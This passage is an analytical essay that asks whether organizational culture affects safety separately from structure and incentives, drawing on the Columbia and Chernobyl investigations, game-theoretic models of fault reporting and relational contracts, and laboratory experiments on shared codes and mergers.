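# Does organizational culture affect safety independently of incentives and structure?

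## What it would mean for culture to be a cause of its own

Organizational culture is the set of beliefs, expectations and norms that an organization's members share and pass on to newcomers. Since the late 1980s, investigators have regularly named it among the causes of disasters in nuclear power, spaceflight, shipping and oil, and regulators and managers have put much effort into improving it. Critics have long objected that this effort is misdirected, because people act as their pay, promotion prospects and reporting lines lead them to, and "culture" is only a name for the resulting habits. The dispute matters to anyone judging a dangerous organization from outside, including a company building advanced AI, because it bears on whether a strong safety culture is evidence of anything beyond the organization's structure and incentives.

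The loss of the space shuttle Columbia illustrates the difficulty. During the launch on 16 January 2003, foam broke off the external tank and hit the left wing at more than 500 miles an hour. Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer who co-chaired the team assessing the damage, wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit, and on 21 January he e-mailed managers in his engineering directorate to ask for this. Other managers had already approached the military. NASA cancelled the request to the military the next morning, after the head of the mission management team found nobody who would say they had a "requirement" for pictures, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision-making during the flight*. That day Rocha drafted an e-mail that called the decision "bordering on irresponsible" and reminded his readers of the NASA posters that told staff to speak up if something was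 not safe, according to *Email message shows shuttle engineer's concern* (2003), a Spacetoday news item. The Los Angeles Times' *E-Mail to Columbia Discounted Danger* reports that he meant it for ten people in shuttle management but held it back out of caution. The shuttle broke up on re-entry on 1 February, and its seven astronauts died.

Rocha asked once through his own directorate and again the following week through mission operations, but he did not tell the programme's managers outright that they were wrong. His later account, *Accident Case Study of Organizational Silence & Communication Breakdown* (Rocha, 2011), contains evidence for every explanation. Nobody had settled which management body owned the foam question, engineers had no clear route for a formal request, and there was launch pressure. There were also the sayings: don't e-mail managers in high positions, prove it's unsafe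 first, you're not a team player. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) held that culture and structure together had as much to do with the accident as the foam. That may well be right, but it leaves open whether Rocha would have sent the e-mail if the sayings had been different and the managers and schedule the same.

### Where culture stops

Formal structure means the written arrangements of authority: ownership, reporting lines, decision rights, budgets and procedures. Formal incentives are the rewards and penalties set by a rule or contract, such as pay, equity, targets, promotion criteria and fines. Safety culture is the part of an organization's culture that concerns how it treats danger. Safety climate is employees' shared perception of how much safety matters at work, which researchers usually measure by survey. At NASA, the structure included safety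 offices funded by the programmes they oversaw, while the culture included a shared expectation that a senior manager would take a direct e-mail badly. A questionnaire asking engineers whether safety came before schedule would have measured climate.

Researchers in the field use the term "culture" much more loosely than this. Edwards, Davey and Armstrong (2013), in *Returning to the roots of culture*, cite a count of more than 164 definitions of organizational culture. They quote the psychologist Edgar Schein, who defines culture as a pattern of assumptions that a group has learned in coping with its problems and teaches to new members as the correct way to think. Hopkins (2018), in *The Use and Abuse of “Culture”*, prefers to define it by collective practices, "the way we do things around here". Hopkins's definition includes conduct and Schein's does not, a difference that matters a great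 deal to whether culture can be a cause of its own.

Peer approval is hard to classify as either culture or incentive. Hopkins imagines a firm where everybody holds the handrail on the stairs. Anyone who lets go gets a reminder or a disapproving look, and the embarrassment can enforce the rule very effectively. An economist may fairly call that look an incentive, since it penalizes an act. But if every penalty is an incentive, culture has no effect apart from incentives by definition, and no experiment or accident record could bear on the matter. It is more useful to ask whether management can change the penalty directly. A board of directors can change a bonus formula at its next meeting, but it can't vote to change what colleagues find embarrassing. In a firm with a different norm, the same look could discourage people from holding the rail. Because the norm determines which behavior colleagues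 penalize, peer approval and disapproval belong with culture. An economist who prefers the wider definition can restate any finding about culture as one about informal incentives without changing its substance, provided she keeps those incentives separate from pay and promotion.

Sanctions from a superior combine culture and structure. *Setting culture apart* (Myers, Nyce and Dekker, 2014) gives the example of surgeons, who can punish a junior on the spot for ignoring their personal way of running an operation. The hospital may add its own sanctions later. A nurse or junior resident with different ideas cannot enforce them. Norms shape what the surgeon disapproves of, but a resident may lose a letter of recommendation over it because of the surgeon's place in the structure. Similarly, "not a team player" is a cultural sanction when a colleague says it at lunch, but a formal incentive when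 it is a criterion in a promotion review.

### Three views and a test

The reflection view is that culture only reflects structure and incentives, and explains nothing more about safety once these are known. Hopkins comes close to this view, arguing that an organization's culture comes from the structures its leaders put in place. The independence view is that changing culture alone, with structure and incentives fixed, changes safety outcomes. The conditional view is that culture changes outcomes only within limits set by structure and incentives. The three views predict different outcomes when culture changes without a change in structure and incentives, or the reverse.

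| | Structure changes, culture does not | Culture changes, structure does not |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection view | Outcomes follow the new structure; leftover beliefs make no difference | Outcomes stay as they were, and the new beliefs wear off |
| Independence view | Some of the old conduct survives the reorganization | Outcomes change |
| Conditional view | Outcomes change if the old structure was the obstacle; otherwise old habits carry on | Outcomes change where people have room to act on the new beliefs, and not where the rules block or punish it |

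The test in the right-hand column is to hold structure and incentives fixed, change culture, and see whether outcomes change. Let S stand for structure and incentives, C for culture and Y for the safety outcome, so that Y = f(S, C). On the reflection view, f(S, C₁) = f(S, C₂) for any two cultures. On the independence view, the two differ. On the conditional view, the size of the difference depends on S, and for some values of S it is zero. The conditional view is the easiest of the three to believe but also the easiest to protect from evidence, because any failure of a culture programme can be explained by saying that S left culture too little room to matter. The view is useful only when someone specifies beforehand the values of S for which culture has no effect.

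Real cases seldom show clearly whether culture or structure was the cause. At NASA, structure explains the recurrence of communication problems at least as well as culture does. After the shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986, a presidential commission called for an independent safety office, and NASA created a headquarters office that July. Seventeen years later, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found the same communication problems and wrote that culture can persist through reorganizations and changes of key personnel. But by the Board's own account, the reform had hardly changed the structure that mattered. The new office's head had no direct authority over safety across the agency, and safety staff still depended on the programmes for funds. In 2003 programmes were still "buying" safety services, in the Board's words, and so paying the experts who were meant to check them.

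The aftermath of Columbia is slightly better evidence. Rocha lists real changes in authority: the engineering director or a designate joined the mission management team, NASA set up an independent technical authority, and dissenting engineers could appeal as far as the agency's administrator. In the same presentation, he warns that the old demand to prove something unsafe was quietly returning, and that managers invited dissent less than they had just after the accident. This is one engineer's impression, and he doesn't measure how schedules and budgets changed over the same period, but old attitudes returning after a change in authority is the pattern to look for.

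Hopkins describes a case that points the other way. Shell was worried about the death rate at a Korean shipyard building vessels for it, so it insisted that the yard dismiss managers when workers died, and safety improved dramatically. Hopkins concludes that cultures begin to change as soon as managers face real consequences, in contrast to consultants who say change takes five to seven years. The case shows that incentives had an effect, but it does not rule out an effect of culture, because Shell also supervised the contract closely and nobody seems to have measured the workers' beliefs before or after.

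Myers and colleagues describe hospital programmes that teach junior members of surgical teams to question the surgeon, and teach surgeons to accept it, without changing the hierarchy. They think it naïve to expect such training to alter who holds power. The programmes come close to testing whether culture affects safety independently of structure, and the argument for them is good. But the paper reports no comparison of complication rates or errors with and without the training, so the effect on safety remains a prediction.

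### Why "structure came first" does not settle it

Defenders of the reflection view often argue that the pay scheme and the organization chart are the real causes, because somebody designed those first and the culture grew up around them. A diagram shows what this argument leaves out.

```
history, early hires ---> culture <--- structure and incentives
                             |                     |
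                             v                     |
                      safety outcomes <------------+
```

However strongly an organization's structure shapes its culture, that culture can still affect safety, just as a domino knocked over by one domino can knock over the next. Evidence that structure produced the culture therefore doesn't settle whether culture affects outcomes, which is the question in dispute.

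In Hopkins's example, few drivers wore seat belts until governments made them compulsory and fined people who did not comply. Drivers then began to wear them, and over time beliefs changed too, so that most people now think belts are a good idea. Hopkins uses this to argue that managers should start with practices and let values follow, which is sensible advice. But if a government now repealed the fine and most drivers kept buckling up, the belief that the fine had produced would be causing the behavior that the fine once caused.

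A stronger version of the argument says that structure completely determines culture, so the left-hand arrow in the diagram, which represents other influences on culture, doesn't exist. In that case nobody would ever observe two cultures under one structure, and the test could only be run by artificial means. Someone who knew the pay scheme could also predict accidents without asking about beliefs, but the pay scheme might still cause accidents through those beliefs. The phrase "adds nothing once these are known" therefore confuses prediction with causation, since culture can add nothing to a prediction and still be a cause of accidents. Whether the left-hand arrow exists is partly an empirical question and partly one for game theory, in which two groups with identical incentives can settle into different stable patterns.

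### The circularity objection

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), a panel of experts that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the term "safety culture" in 1986, in its first report on the Chernobyl accident. The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) defined it as the assembly of characteristics and attitudes, in organizations and individuals, which establishes that safety issues get the attention they deserve as an overriding priority. INSAG wanted the concept to be "attitudinal as well as structural", and its list of requirements includes reporting lines, resources, and rewards and sanctions. The concept is unobjectionable as a checklist for plant operators, but it fails as the name of a cause for two reasons. First, it includes structure and incentives, so nobody can hold them fixed while safety culture varies. Second, it includes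 the result. A plant where safety issues don't get due attention lacks a safety culture by definition, so the lack of a safety culture explains very little about why the plant neglected safety.

Myers and colleagues raise this objection to safety research in general. If culture includes hierarchy, the division of labour and everyday behaviour, they argue, it becomes hard to say what isn't culture, and hard to distinguish culture from the outcomes it is supposed to cause. They propose using the word only for shared meanings, norms, beliefs and values, and treating conduct and organization as separate things that culture may or may not influence. For instance, a company may appoint safety officers because of a leader's convictions, or because it wants to cut costs or placate a regulator. The posts are part of the division of labour, and the officers' beliefs about who is to blame for accidents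 are part of culture.

Hopkins sees the same danger but draws the opposite conclusion. He keeps the broad definition, because managers can observe and change practices, and mostly gives up using culture as an explanation. His phrase for the BP refinery at Texas City before its fatal explosion in 2005, a "culture of casual compliance", usefully describes many separate lapses, but offering it as the reason for any one of them explains little and tends to end the inquiry early. Both positions are coherent, but only the narrower definition lets us ask whether culture is a cause.

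Myers and colleagues also raise a doubt that applies even under the narrower definition. Some social scientists hold that culture acts as a cause in many ways that are hard to trace, while others hold that cause and effect, in the natural-science sense, do not apply to culture at all. If the second position is correct, it rules out the independence view, but it also rules out the reflection view's claim that structure "produces" culture. Moreover, passing the test does not require a law of nature, only that accidents, or the conduct that leads to them, become more or less frequent when shared beliefs change and everything else stays the same.

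A measure of culture for that test must record beliefs and expectations separately from conduct, injuries and the organization chart. For example, "Do people here report hazards?" is a question about behaviour, while "What would your colleagues think of someone who e-mailed the programme manager about a hazard?" is about a norm. It must also be possible for a site to score well and then have an explosion. The answers must be collected before the outcome is known, and from more than one level of the organization, because the National Academies' *Safety Culture*, a chapter on offshore oil and gas, notes that senior executives consistently rate safety culture higher than middle managers and front-line staff do.

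Climate surveys meet these conditions only in part. The National Academies chapter cites several meta-analyses linking stronger safety culture to better compliance and fewer accidents, and treats culture as an influence on both. But it also describes climate as a shared view of what the organization expects, supports and rewards. Employees who say that management rewards safety may just be accurately describing how management pays and promotes them. The reflection view would also predict a correlation between such answers and accident rates.

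### Confounds that recur

Even a clean measure of culture can mislead when something else differs along with culture. Equipment is the clearest example, as Chernobyl shows. INSAG's 1986 report relied on a Soviet account that stressed operators' violations of the rules. INSAG shifted the emphasis to the reactor in *The Chernobyl Accident* (IAEA, 1992). Inserting the control rods in an emergency could at first increase the reaction in the lower part of the core, a flaw that engineers had seen at another plant in 1983 and left uncorrected. The operators had no convenient reading of the margin that kept the reactor stable, and some of their alleged violations, such as running for long at low power, had broken no rule then in force. INSAG still found a deficient safety culture, now among designers and regulators as well as operators. It had some independent grounds, since the operators had changed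 the test conditions on the spot when they could not reach the planned power. But INSAG kept its diagnosis while so many of the facts behind it changed that it is hard to call the diagnosis tested, and a crew with the same habits at a safer reactor might never have been noticed.

Leadership is harder to separate out. A new chief executive who talks about safety usually changes budgets and reporting lines in the same year, and Schein, quoted by Hopkins, includes what leaders "measure, control, reward" among the ways they create culture. Staff selection raises a different problem. If cautious people apply to a plant and reckless ones leave it, its workforce will hold cautious beliefs and have fewer accidents even if no norm has changed anyone's conduct.

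The last confound is that investigators start with an accident and look back for the attitudes that led to it. They rarely examine organizations that had the same attitudes but no accident. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted at least eight missed opportunities to discover the damage to the wing. Two flights before Columbia's last, a large piece of foam had come off the same part of the tank and dented an electronics box on one of the boosters. NASA accepted the risk and flew the next mission, which returned safely.

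## Why the same incentives can sustain different behaviour

When each employee's best choice depends on what colleagues will do, the same incentives can support several stable patterns of behaviour, and employees' expectations of one another determine which pattern they follow. This result comes from game theory, the mathematical study of such decisions. It gives a reason to doubt the strongest form of the reflection view, which holds that two organizations with the same structure and incentives must end up with the same culture.

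The idea goes back to an exercise that the economist Thomas Schelling described in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Two strangers have to meet in New York City but cannot communicate beforehand. Schelling told the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond that he designed it to find out whether people could coordinate without talking. According to the American Economic Association, a common answer was to wait under the clock at Grand Central Station at noon. Anywhere else in Manhattan would have worked equally well if both strangers had picked it. Each possible meeting place is therefore an equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour in which nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour. Grand Central is also a focal point, a solution people converge on because each expects the others to see it as the obvious one. Someone who knew only the payoffs (meeting is good, missing each other is bad) could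 not have predicted that people would choose Grand Central.

The strangers do equally well wherever they meet. In matters of safety, one pattern can be worse for everybody and still be stable.

### A reporting game

Suppose two engineers at the same firm notice the same fault, and each must decide whether to raise it without knowing what the other will do. If both raise it, management fixes the fault and each gets a payoff of 4. If only one raises it, management overrules that engineer, who loses time and standing with management and gets 0. An engineer who stays silent gets 3 whatever the other does. The numbers are illustrative.

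| | Colleague raises it | Colleague stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Engineer raises it** | 4 for each | 0 for the engineer, 3 for the colleague |
| **Engineer stays silent** | 3 for the engineer, 0 for the colleague | 3 for each |

These payoffs leave out colleagues' approval and disapproval, which belong with culture. The lone objector gets 0 because managers discount a single voice.

Both patterns are equilibria. Raising the fault yields 4 rather than 3 if the colleague also raises it, and silence yields 3 rather than 0 if the colleague stays silent. Let p be the engineer's estimate of the probability that the colleague will raise the fault. Raising it yields 4p on average and silence always yields 3, so raising it is the better choice only if p is above 0.75.

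Two firms with this same table can behave differently. At one, engineers think there is a 90 percent chance that a colleague will speak up, so raising a fault is worth 3.6 and they raise faults. At the other, they put the chance at 50 percent, so raising a fault is worth 2 and they keep quiet. Experience then confirms the expectations at each firm. In the notation of the earlier test, f(S, C₁) and f(S, C₂) differ, and this difference doesn't require the engineers at either firm to prefer conformity.

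The engineers at the silent firm would all prefer the other pattern, because it would give each of them 4 instead of 3. Their silence therefore doesn't show that they care less about safety, and a manager who lectures them on its importance will be telling them what they already believe. The manager has to change what each engineer expects colleagues to do. A poster urging staff to speak up, like those at NASA, helps only if each engineer thinks that colleagues will act on it.

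Management can also change the payoffs. Suppose it pays a shipping bonus b to any engineer who stays silent, and guarantees a lone objector a protected payoff g in place of 0. Silence now brings 3 + b, and raising the fault brings 4p + g(1 − p). For g below 4, raising pays if

p > (3 + b − g) / (4 − g).

| Shipping bonus b | Protected payoff g | Raising pays if p is above | Stable patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
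| 0 | 0 | 0.75 | Reporting or silence |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.875 | Reporting or silence |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 | Reporting or silence |
| 0 | 2 | 0.5 | Reporting or silence |
| 1.2 | 0 | Never pays | Silence only |
| 0 | 3.2 | Always pays | Reporting only |

Open reporting collapses once b exceeds 1, because even an engineer who is certain of support gets 4 for speaking and more than 4 for keeping quiet. Silence collapses once g exceeds 3 + b, because objecting alone then pays better than saying nothing. Culture decides the outcome only between these limits. (A firm that set g above 4 would create an odd problem of its own, since each engineer would then hope to be the only one to object.)

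This is the conditional view with its limits stated in advance, but those limits are hard to find in a real firm. An employment contract may specify the bonus, but nobody writes down what an engineer stands to lose by objecting alone, or how much the people who found a fault value having it fixed.

Incentives also matter between the limits, because they move the threshold. Suppose a new hire has no idea what colleagues will do and assumes even odds. If b and g are both zero, the new hire stays silent. If b stays at zero but g is above 2, the same person speaks up. Protection for objectors that is too weak to guarantee a reporting culture can therefore still help one start.

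### What culture adds to a contract

The game has only one kind of event, and both engineers know the choices open to them, but real hazards often take a form that nobody planned for. Kreps (1990), in *Corporate culture and economic theory*, applied Schelling's idea to this problem, and Itoh (2016), in *A Retrospective*, lays out the argument. An employer and an employee who expect to work together for years cannot list in a contract everything that might happen, so they leave the gaps to one party's judgement, usually the employer's. The employee accepts this only if the employer will use the authority fairly, which the employer has reason to do to protect its reputation.

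But a reputation for fairness works only if people can tell what fairness required. After an unforeseen event, the two sides may honestly disagree about that. Kreps's solution is a general principle that both sides know beforehand and can apply to the new case. He defines corporate culture as partly this principle and partly the means of communicating it, so that subordinates can check whether their superiors are following it. In his words, it covers "how things are done, and how they are meant to be done". With a principle such as "if in doubt, stop the job", an engineer would know what to do about a strange instrument reading and could judge whether the manager's response was legitimate.

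Culture in this account still depends on an incentive, which is the firm's interest in protecting its reputation. That interest sustains a relational contract, an unwritten understanding that no court can enforce and that the parties keep because they value their future dealings. The principle determines which acts would damage the firm's reputation. Two firms with equally valuable reputations could therefore protect them by different conduct, one by never missing a delivery date and the other by never shipping over an engineer's objection. If the owners stopped caring about the future, perhaps because they were about to sell, neither principle would constrain them.

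*Corporate Culture as a Theory of the Firm* (Gorton and Zentefis, 2021) treats culture as an alternative to detailed contracts. A manager who buys a component from a supplier relies on payment terms and the threat of a lawsuit, but the contract will always have gaps. For example, it can require a pressure test but can't list every odd noise that should make a technician stop the test. A manager who has employees make the component pays them a fixed wage and relies mainly on social pressure to fill the gaps.

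Their model puts this in an equation. Let x be an employee's behaviour on some scale, say from careless to cautious. The employee's utility is

U = w − λ₁(x − own)² − λ₂(x − team)² − λ₃(x − firm)²

Here w is the wage; "own", "team" and "firm" are the behaviours that fit the employee's personal culture, the team's culture and the company's; and each λ measures how unpleasant it is to depart from one of them. The employee's best choice is an average of the three behaviours, weighted in proportion to the λs. The wage doesn't affect this choice because it is the same whatever the employee does. If, to use invented figures, the employee's own standard of caution is 8 out of 10, the team's is 2 and the company's is 6, with weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the employee chooses a caution level of 4.4. The same person on the same wage would choose 7.4 in a team whose standard is 8.

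That result supports the independence view less strongly than it appears to, because it follows from an assumption. Gorton and Zentefis build the discomfort of nonconformity into people's preferences, so culture is bound to affect conduct. The reporting game reaches a similar result with fewer assumptions. The two models also differ in whether incentives can override culture. If we add to Gorton and Zentefis's equation a bonus that rewards each step away from caution, the employee becomes less cautious by a fixed amount, but moving to the more careful team still adds three points however large the bonus is. In the reporting game, a large enough bonus makes culture irrelevant. Gorton and Zentefis's model seems to suit conduct that varies by degree, such as how thoroughly someone inspects a weld. The reporting game suits acts that succeed only with support, such as objecting to a launch.

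The economist Eric Van den Steen treats culture as shared beliefs and values, and his work suggests that a strong culture is not necessarily a safe one. In *Culture Clash*, he derives that when members of a firm think alike, managers delegate more and monitor less, and people work harder, communicate more and coordinate faster. They also experiment less and collect less information, because people who already agree on the answer have little reason to test it. For example, a team whose members all believe that falling foam is harmless will see little reason to request photographs to check for damage.

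*On the origin of shared beliefs (and corporate culture)* (Van den Steen, 2010) shows that beliefs become more uniform in older and more successful firms. The familiar finding that firms with strong cultures perform better may therefore reflect success producing the culture. In the model in *Birds of a Feather . . . Enforce Social Norms?* (Li and Van den Steen, 2019), people sometimes enforce norms that go against their own beliefs and values, and an organization's norms can drift away from what its members think. An engineer might then privately approve of a colleague's objection and still tell the colleague off for raising it. A survey of private opinion at such a firm would show strong support for speaking up but poorly predict who does.

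### A merger in the laboratory

Shared knowledge is the easiest of these versions of culture to create in a laboratory. Crémer (1993), in *Corporate Culture*, defines culture as knowledge that a substantial portion of a firm's employees share but the population they come from does not. In his model, a firm has to coordinate its response to messages from outside, and members who already know the same things spend less time explaining them to each other. The economist Kenneth Arrow had earlier described such knowledge as a set of codes. These codes depend on a firm's history, so two equally efficient firms can have very different ones.

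In *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure*, Weber and Camerer (2003) had pairs of students at two American universities build codes of this kind. Each pair, or "firm", received the same 16 photographs of office scenes. In each of 20 rounds, the experimenters showed one student, the "manager", eight of the photographs in a certain order, and the manager had to describe them so that the other, the "employee", could pick out the same eight in the same order. The two swapped roles each round. Each earned a dollar minus the completion time in seconds divided by 300, so faster pairs earned more.

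The average time per round fell from 249 seconds in the first round to 48 seconds by round 20. One pair first described a picture at length, mentioning its two men in ties, its woman with short blond hair and its charts on computer screens, but after several rounds called it just "PowerPoint". Other pairs called the same picture "Guy hunching" or "Woman sitting, smiling".

Weber and Camerer then merged the firms two at a time. One firm, chosen at random, supplied the manager and one employee, and the other supplied a second employee. The manager described the pictures to both employees at once. The pay formula stayed the same, with the manager earning the average of the two employees' earnings. Completion time rose from 48 seconds to 130 in the first round after the merger, and average times for the first five rounds were longer than before the merger in all 11 sessions. Even the employee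 who already knew the manager's code slowed down. In the last five of the ten rounds after the merger, the average fell to 61 seconds, still above the separate firms' average of 52 in their last five rounds.

Weber and Camerer ran five control sessions, in which groups of three worked together from the start, to check whether managing two employees is harder than managing one. These groups took about as long as the pairs over 20 rounds, so group size is an unlikely explanation.

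Before the merger, the students forecast that the rounds after it would take an average of 69 seconds, but they took 86. Of the 43 usable forecasts, 33 were too optimistic, although the students had seen both firms' past times and could earn up to $10 for accuracy if left out of the merged firm. Afterwards, they tended to blame members of the other firm. Employees from the acquired firm rated their old manager's competence at 6.7 out of 9 and their new manager's at 4.8. Managers also rated the newcomer below their old partner, though the difference was not statistically significant. Yet the manager and the familiar employee both acknowledged that the newcomer had the harder task. One manager, whose firm identified a picture by its coffee mugs, lost patience when a newcomer asked whether it had a cupboard in the back, the detail her old firm had used.

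This is good evidence that shared codes affect performance when the pay formula stays the same. The experimenters saw the codes form, chose at random which firm took over the other, and knew what everyone earned. The experiment is weaker evidence about why performance fell, because the newcomer had a rival code, lacked the manager's code, and was a stranger to the manager. Adding someone with no code to an established pair, as a further control, would have helped to separate these possible causes. Weber and Camerer suggest that a fresh recruit might learn faster than an acquired employee.

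The experiment did not test values or safety. Everyone wanted the same thing, nobody risked a penalty for speaking, and Weber and Camerer say they use shared language as a metaphor for culture more broadly. Each firm's code worked well until the two firms had to work together, so the experiment supports the claim that it matters whether people share a code. The outcome of the reporting game depends on which of two shared expectations people have, which a picture-naming task cannot test.

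### Which culture arises?

Multiple equilibria explain why several cultures are possible under the same incentives, but the theory is much weaker at predicting which one a firm will have. *Cultural contingency and economic function*, a commentary from the law-and-economics side, points out that when payoffs don't settle what players initially expect of each other, something else must settle it. It adds that game theory made little progress on focal points in the four decades after Schelling. According to the American Economic Association, economists tended to regard focal points as a sociological mystery. Kreps conceded in 1990 that his account would be incomplete until economists had a framework for dealing with the unforeseen.

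History is the most promising explanation, and the reporting game shows how it could work. Suppose 80 percent of engineers at each of two large plants raised faults last year, and everyone expects colleagues to behave this year as they did last year. The first plant has no bonus, so the threshold is 0.75 and everybody raises faults. The second plant introduces a shipping bonus of 0.5, which raises the threshold to 0.875, and nobody raises faults. A year later, the second plant abolishes the bonus. Its engineers now have the same incentives as those at the first plant, but they stay silent because they expect their colleagues to do what they did the year before.

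A defender of the reflection view can reply that incentives still caused the difference, only earlier. That is true in this example, but it is a large concession, because the defender now needs to know every past bonus as well as the present incentives. Something other than a bonus could also have caused the difference. A false rumour that management had sacked someone for objecting could have silenced workers at the second plant just as thoroughly.

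*Joint Dynamics of Organizational Culture, Design, and Performance* (Besley and Persson, 2017) gives a fuller account of how a culture takes hold. In its model, junior managers adopt one of two group identities, more likely the one that seems to benefit them more. The leader delegates more readily when senior managers share her aims. Delegation lets those managers pursue the projects they prefer, which affects how much each identity benefits the managers who hold it. Organizations with the same technology and market but different starting conditions can settle into different cultures, and a culture that serves the organization badly can last. Besley and Persson give the example of IBM, whose managers were attached to mainframe computers while its share of the overall computer market fell from 60 percent in 1970 to 32 percent by 1980.

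Delegation, however, assigns decision rights, so it is part of formal structure. In Besley and Persson's model, a culture persists together with the structure that suits it. This is evidence against the idea that technology and markets determine how people behave, but unlike the reporting game, it does not show two cultures surviving under one structure.

Gorton and Zentefis also conclude that culture persists, but for a different reason. Employees interpret a new chief executive's words through the culture they already have, so large changes are harder to make than small ones. In Easley and O'Hara's *Social and Economic Networks in Corporate Culture* (2025), each employee's cooperation depends on how others behave in their networks at work and outside it. All these models explain more about how a culture lasts or spreads than about how it began.

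Unless investigators know the starting point independently of the behaviour they are explaining, the theory can become as circular as the early definitions of safety culture. An investigator who finds silence can always say that the firm was in the silent equilibrium. Researchers could test the theory by asking engineers how likely a colleague is to back them if they object, then recording who objects over the following year. If engineers under the same incentives object equally often whether they put that chance at 90 percent or 30 percent, the reporting game is the wrong model of their firm.

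## Why good practices fail to spread between similar firms

Large differences between similar firms last for years. This is puzzling if the same incentives can support both good and bad patterns of behaviour, because firms stuck in a bad pattern should want to copy the others. The economist Chad Syverson compared American factories within narrowly defined industries and found that a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes almost twice as much as one at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. (The average gap was 0.651 in natural logarithms, which is a ratio of 1.92.) The exact ratio depends on how statisticians treat errors and missing answers. Rotemberg and White (2021), in *Plant-to-Table(s and Figures)*, show that factories' original answers to the Census Bureau vary substantially more than the edited data researchers commonly use.

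Comparing units within one company rules out some obvious explanations. *What Do Managers Do?* (Gibbons and Henderson, 2012) describes a study of 41 operating units in the food division of a large American corporation. The units used essentially the same technology to make nearly identical products for very similar customers, but the best was three times as productive as the worst. After the researchers controlled for the local labour market, market size, unionization, age of equipment, product quality and local monopoly power, the best unit was still twice as productive.

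Good practices may fail to spread because managers at a lagging firm don't know they are behind, don't know what to do about it, or face too little competition to care. None of these reasons explains why other carmakers struggled for so long to imitate Toyota. They knew they were behind, spent heavily to catch up, and could read more than 300 books on Toyota's methods. General Motors even ran a plant jointly with Toyota, NUMMI in California. In *Relational Contracts and Organizational Capabilities* (2012), Gibbons and Henderson argue that managers in this position can't get their organizations to adopt the practices they have learned about, because those practices depend on relational contracts.

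### A promise that enforces itself

Gibbons and Henderson's example from Toyota is the andon cord, a rope along the assembly line. A worker who sees a problem pulls the cord to alert a supervisor. If the supervisor can't solve the problem, the line may stop, which is extremely disruptive. Workers who pull the cord rely on an unwritten promise that supervisors will help them and won't punish them for an honest alarm.

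Management keeps such a promise, in this theory, only if breaking it costs more than it gains. Let C be what management earns in each period while both sides cooperate, D what it earns in the period when it breaks the promise, and P what it earns in every period afterwards, once workers have stopped cooperating. The promise is self-enforcing if

D − C < (C − P) / r.

The left side is the immediate gain from breaking the promise, and the right side is the present value of the future cooperation management would lose. The discount rate r is higher when people are impatient or the relationship may end soon.

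Suppose a plant earns 100 a quarter while workers use the cord properly. If management broke its promise and punished anyone who pulled it, the plant could push out extra cars and earn 120 this quarter, but workers would then hide faults and earnings would fall to 96 a quarter. Management would gain 20 now and lose 4 in every later quarter. At a discount rate of 5 percent a quarter, those later losses have a present value of 80, so management keeps its promise. The table changes one thing at a time, using the same invented figures.

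| Situation | Gain from breaking the promise | Value of future cooperation | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable plant | 20 | 80 | Kept |
| Manager has a one-in-five chance of leaving each quarter | 20 | 13 | Broken |
| One unexpected rush order | 90 | 80 | Broken |
| Plant would earn 99.2 without workers' cooperation | 20 | 16 | Broken |

The second row assumes that the manager's pay follows the plant's earnings and stops when the manager leaves. The third shows how a promise can hold for years and fail when it is most expensive to keep. In the last row, better sensors or written procedures let the plant do nearly as well without its workers' goodwill, so management loses little by betraying them. Gibbons (2021), in *Deals That Start When You Sign Them*, describes a similar result from a model of bonuses that he built with George Baker and Kevin Murphy. A formal contract that is imperfect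 but fairly good can make every informal promise impossible, because a firm that breaks its word can fall back on the formal contract.

Some evidence from outside firms supports this logic. Gibbons and Henderson cite a laboratory experiment in which players cooperated more often when their game was more likely to continue. They also cite a study of 98 nationalizations of foreign-owned oil assets, which found that governments were more likely to seize them when oil prices were high.

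So far, the theory fits the reflection view quite well, since ownership, job tenure and targets all affect whether a promise is believable. But meeting the condition only makes cooperation possible. As in the reporting game, silence can also be stable under the same payoffs. If workers expect punishment, they never pull the cord, and management then has no cooperation to lose.

### Agreeing on what the promise means

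The condition above concerns what Gibbons and Henderson call the problem of credibility, which is whether one side believes the other will keep its promise. They add a problem of clarity, which is whether both sides understand the promise the same way. A rival could install a cord and print Toyota's instructions within weeks. Its workers would still not know which faults justified stopping the line, or whether a supervisor would treat a false alarm as an honest mistake or as an excuse for a rest. They would also need to know what supervisors stood to gain by breaking the promise. In a plant where everyone cooperates, newcomers never see a broken promise or the retaliation for it, so they have to infer both.

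Two sides can misunderstand each other for years without noticing. After the Swiss bank Credit Suisse took control of the American investment bank First Boston, the whole industry did badly for two years and bonuses were low everywhere. In the third year, First Boston did better than before but worse than its competitors. Credit Suisse raised bonuses, but not to the level rivals were paying. The bankers thought the understanding was to match the market, while Credit Suisse thought it was to pay for performance. Both policies had produced the same bonuses until then. Credit Suisse kept to its interpretation, and many prominent bankers left.

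The problems of credibility and clarity also make each other harder to solve. When a worker stops the line and nobody finds a fault, the supervisor can't tell whether the worker misunderstood the rule, exploited it or was unlucky. Gibbons and Henderson describe a model by the economist Sylvain Chassang in which a manager has to learn which of a worker's actions are useful. Even a useful action sometimes produces nothing, so to deter shirking the manager must sometimes punish honest effort. Because learning involves such punishment, the manager and worker may sensibly stop once they have found a few useful actions. Pairs that start out identical can then settle into different ways of working, some much less productive than others, just because different opportunities came up early.

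This explains how a rival could copy Toyota's rulebook without matching its results, but Gibbons and Henderson call it a hypothesis that still needs careful testing. Their main cases are successful companies that they chose because the relational contracts there worked.

### Rules and principles in the laboratory

In *Building an Equilibrium*, Gibbons, Grieder and colleagues (2021) tested whether agreeing on a general principle solves the clarity problem, much as Kreps had proposed. They put 242 students into 121 buyer-seller pairs. In every round, the seller chose a quality from 0 to 10, with higher quality costing more, and the buyer chose a price. The players knew that the game would change after five rounds, but not how. Before playing, each pair had 15 minutes to chat and write a nonbinding joint statement about how they would play.

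At first, the best arrangement was a quality of 10 at a price of 70, which gave each player 30 points. The change doubled the product's value to the buyer, so the same price would give the buyer 130 points and the seller 30. In about a third of rounds, the buyer could also get top quality elsewhere for 40, in which case the seller bore the production cost and received no payment. A pair that had agreed only on "quality 10, price 70" had no guidance about what to do after the change.

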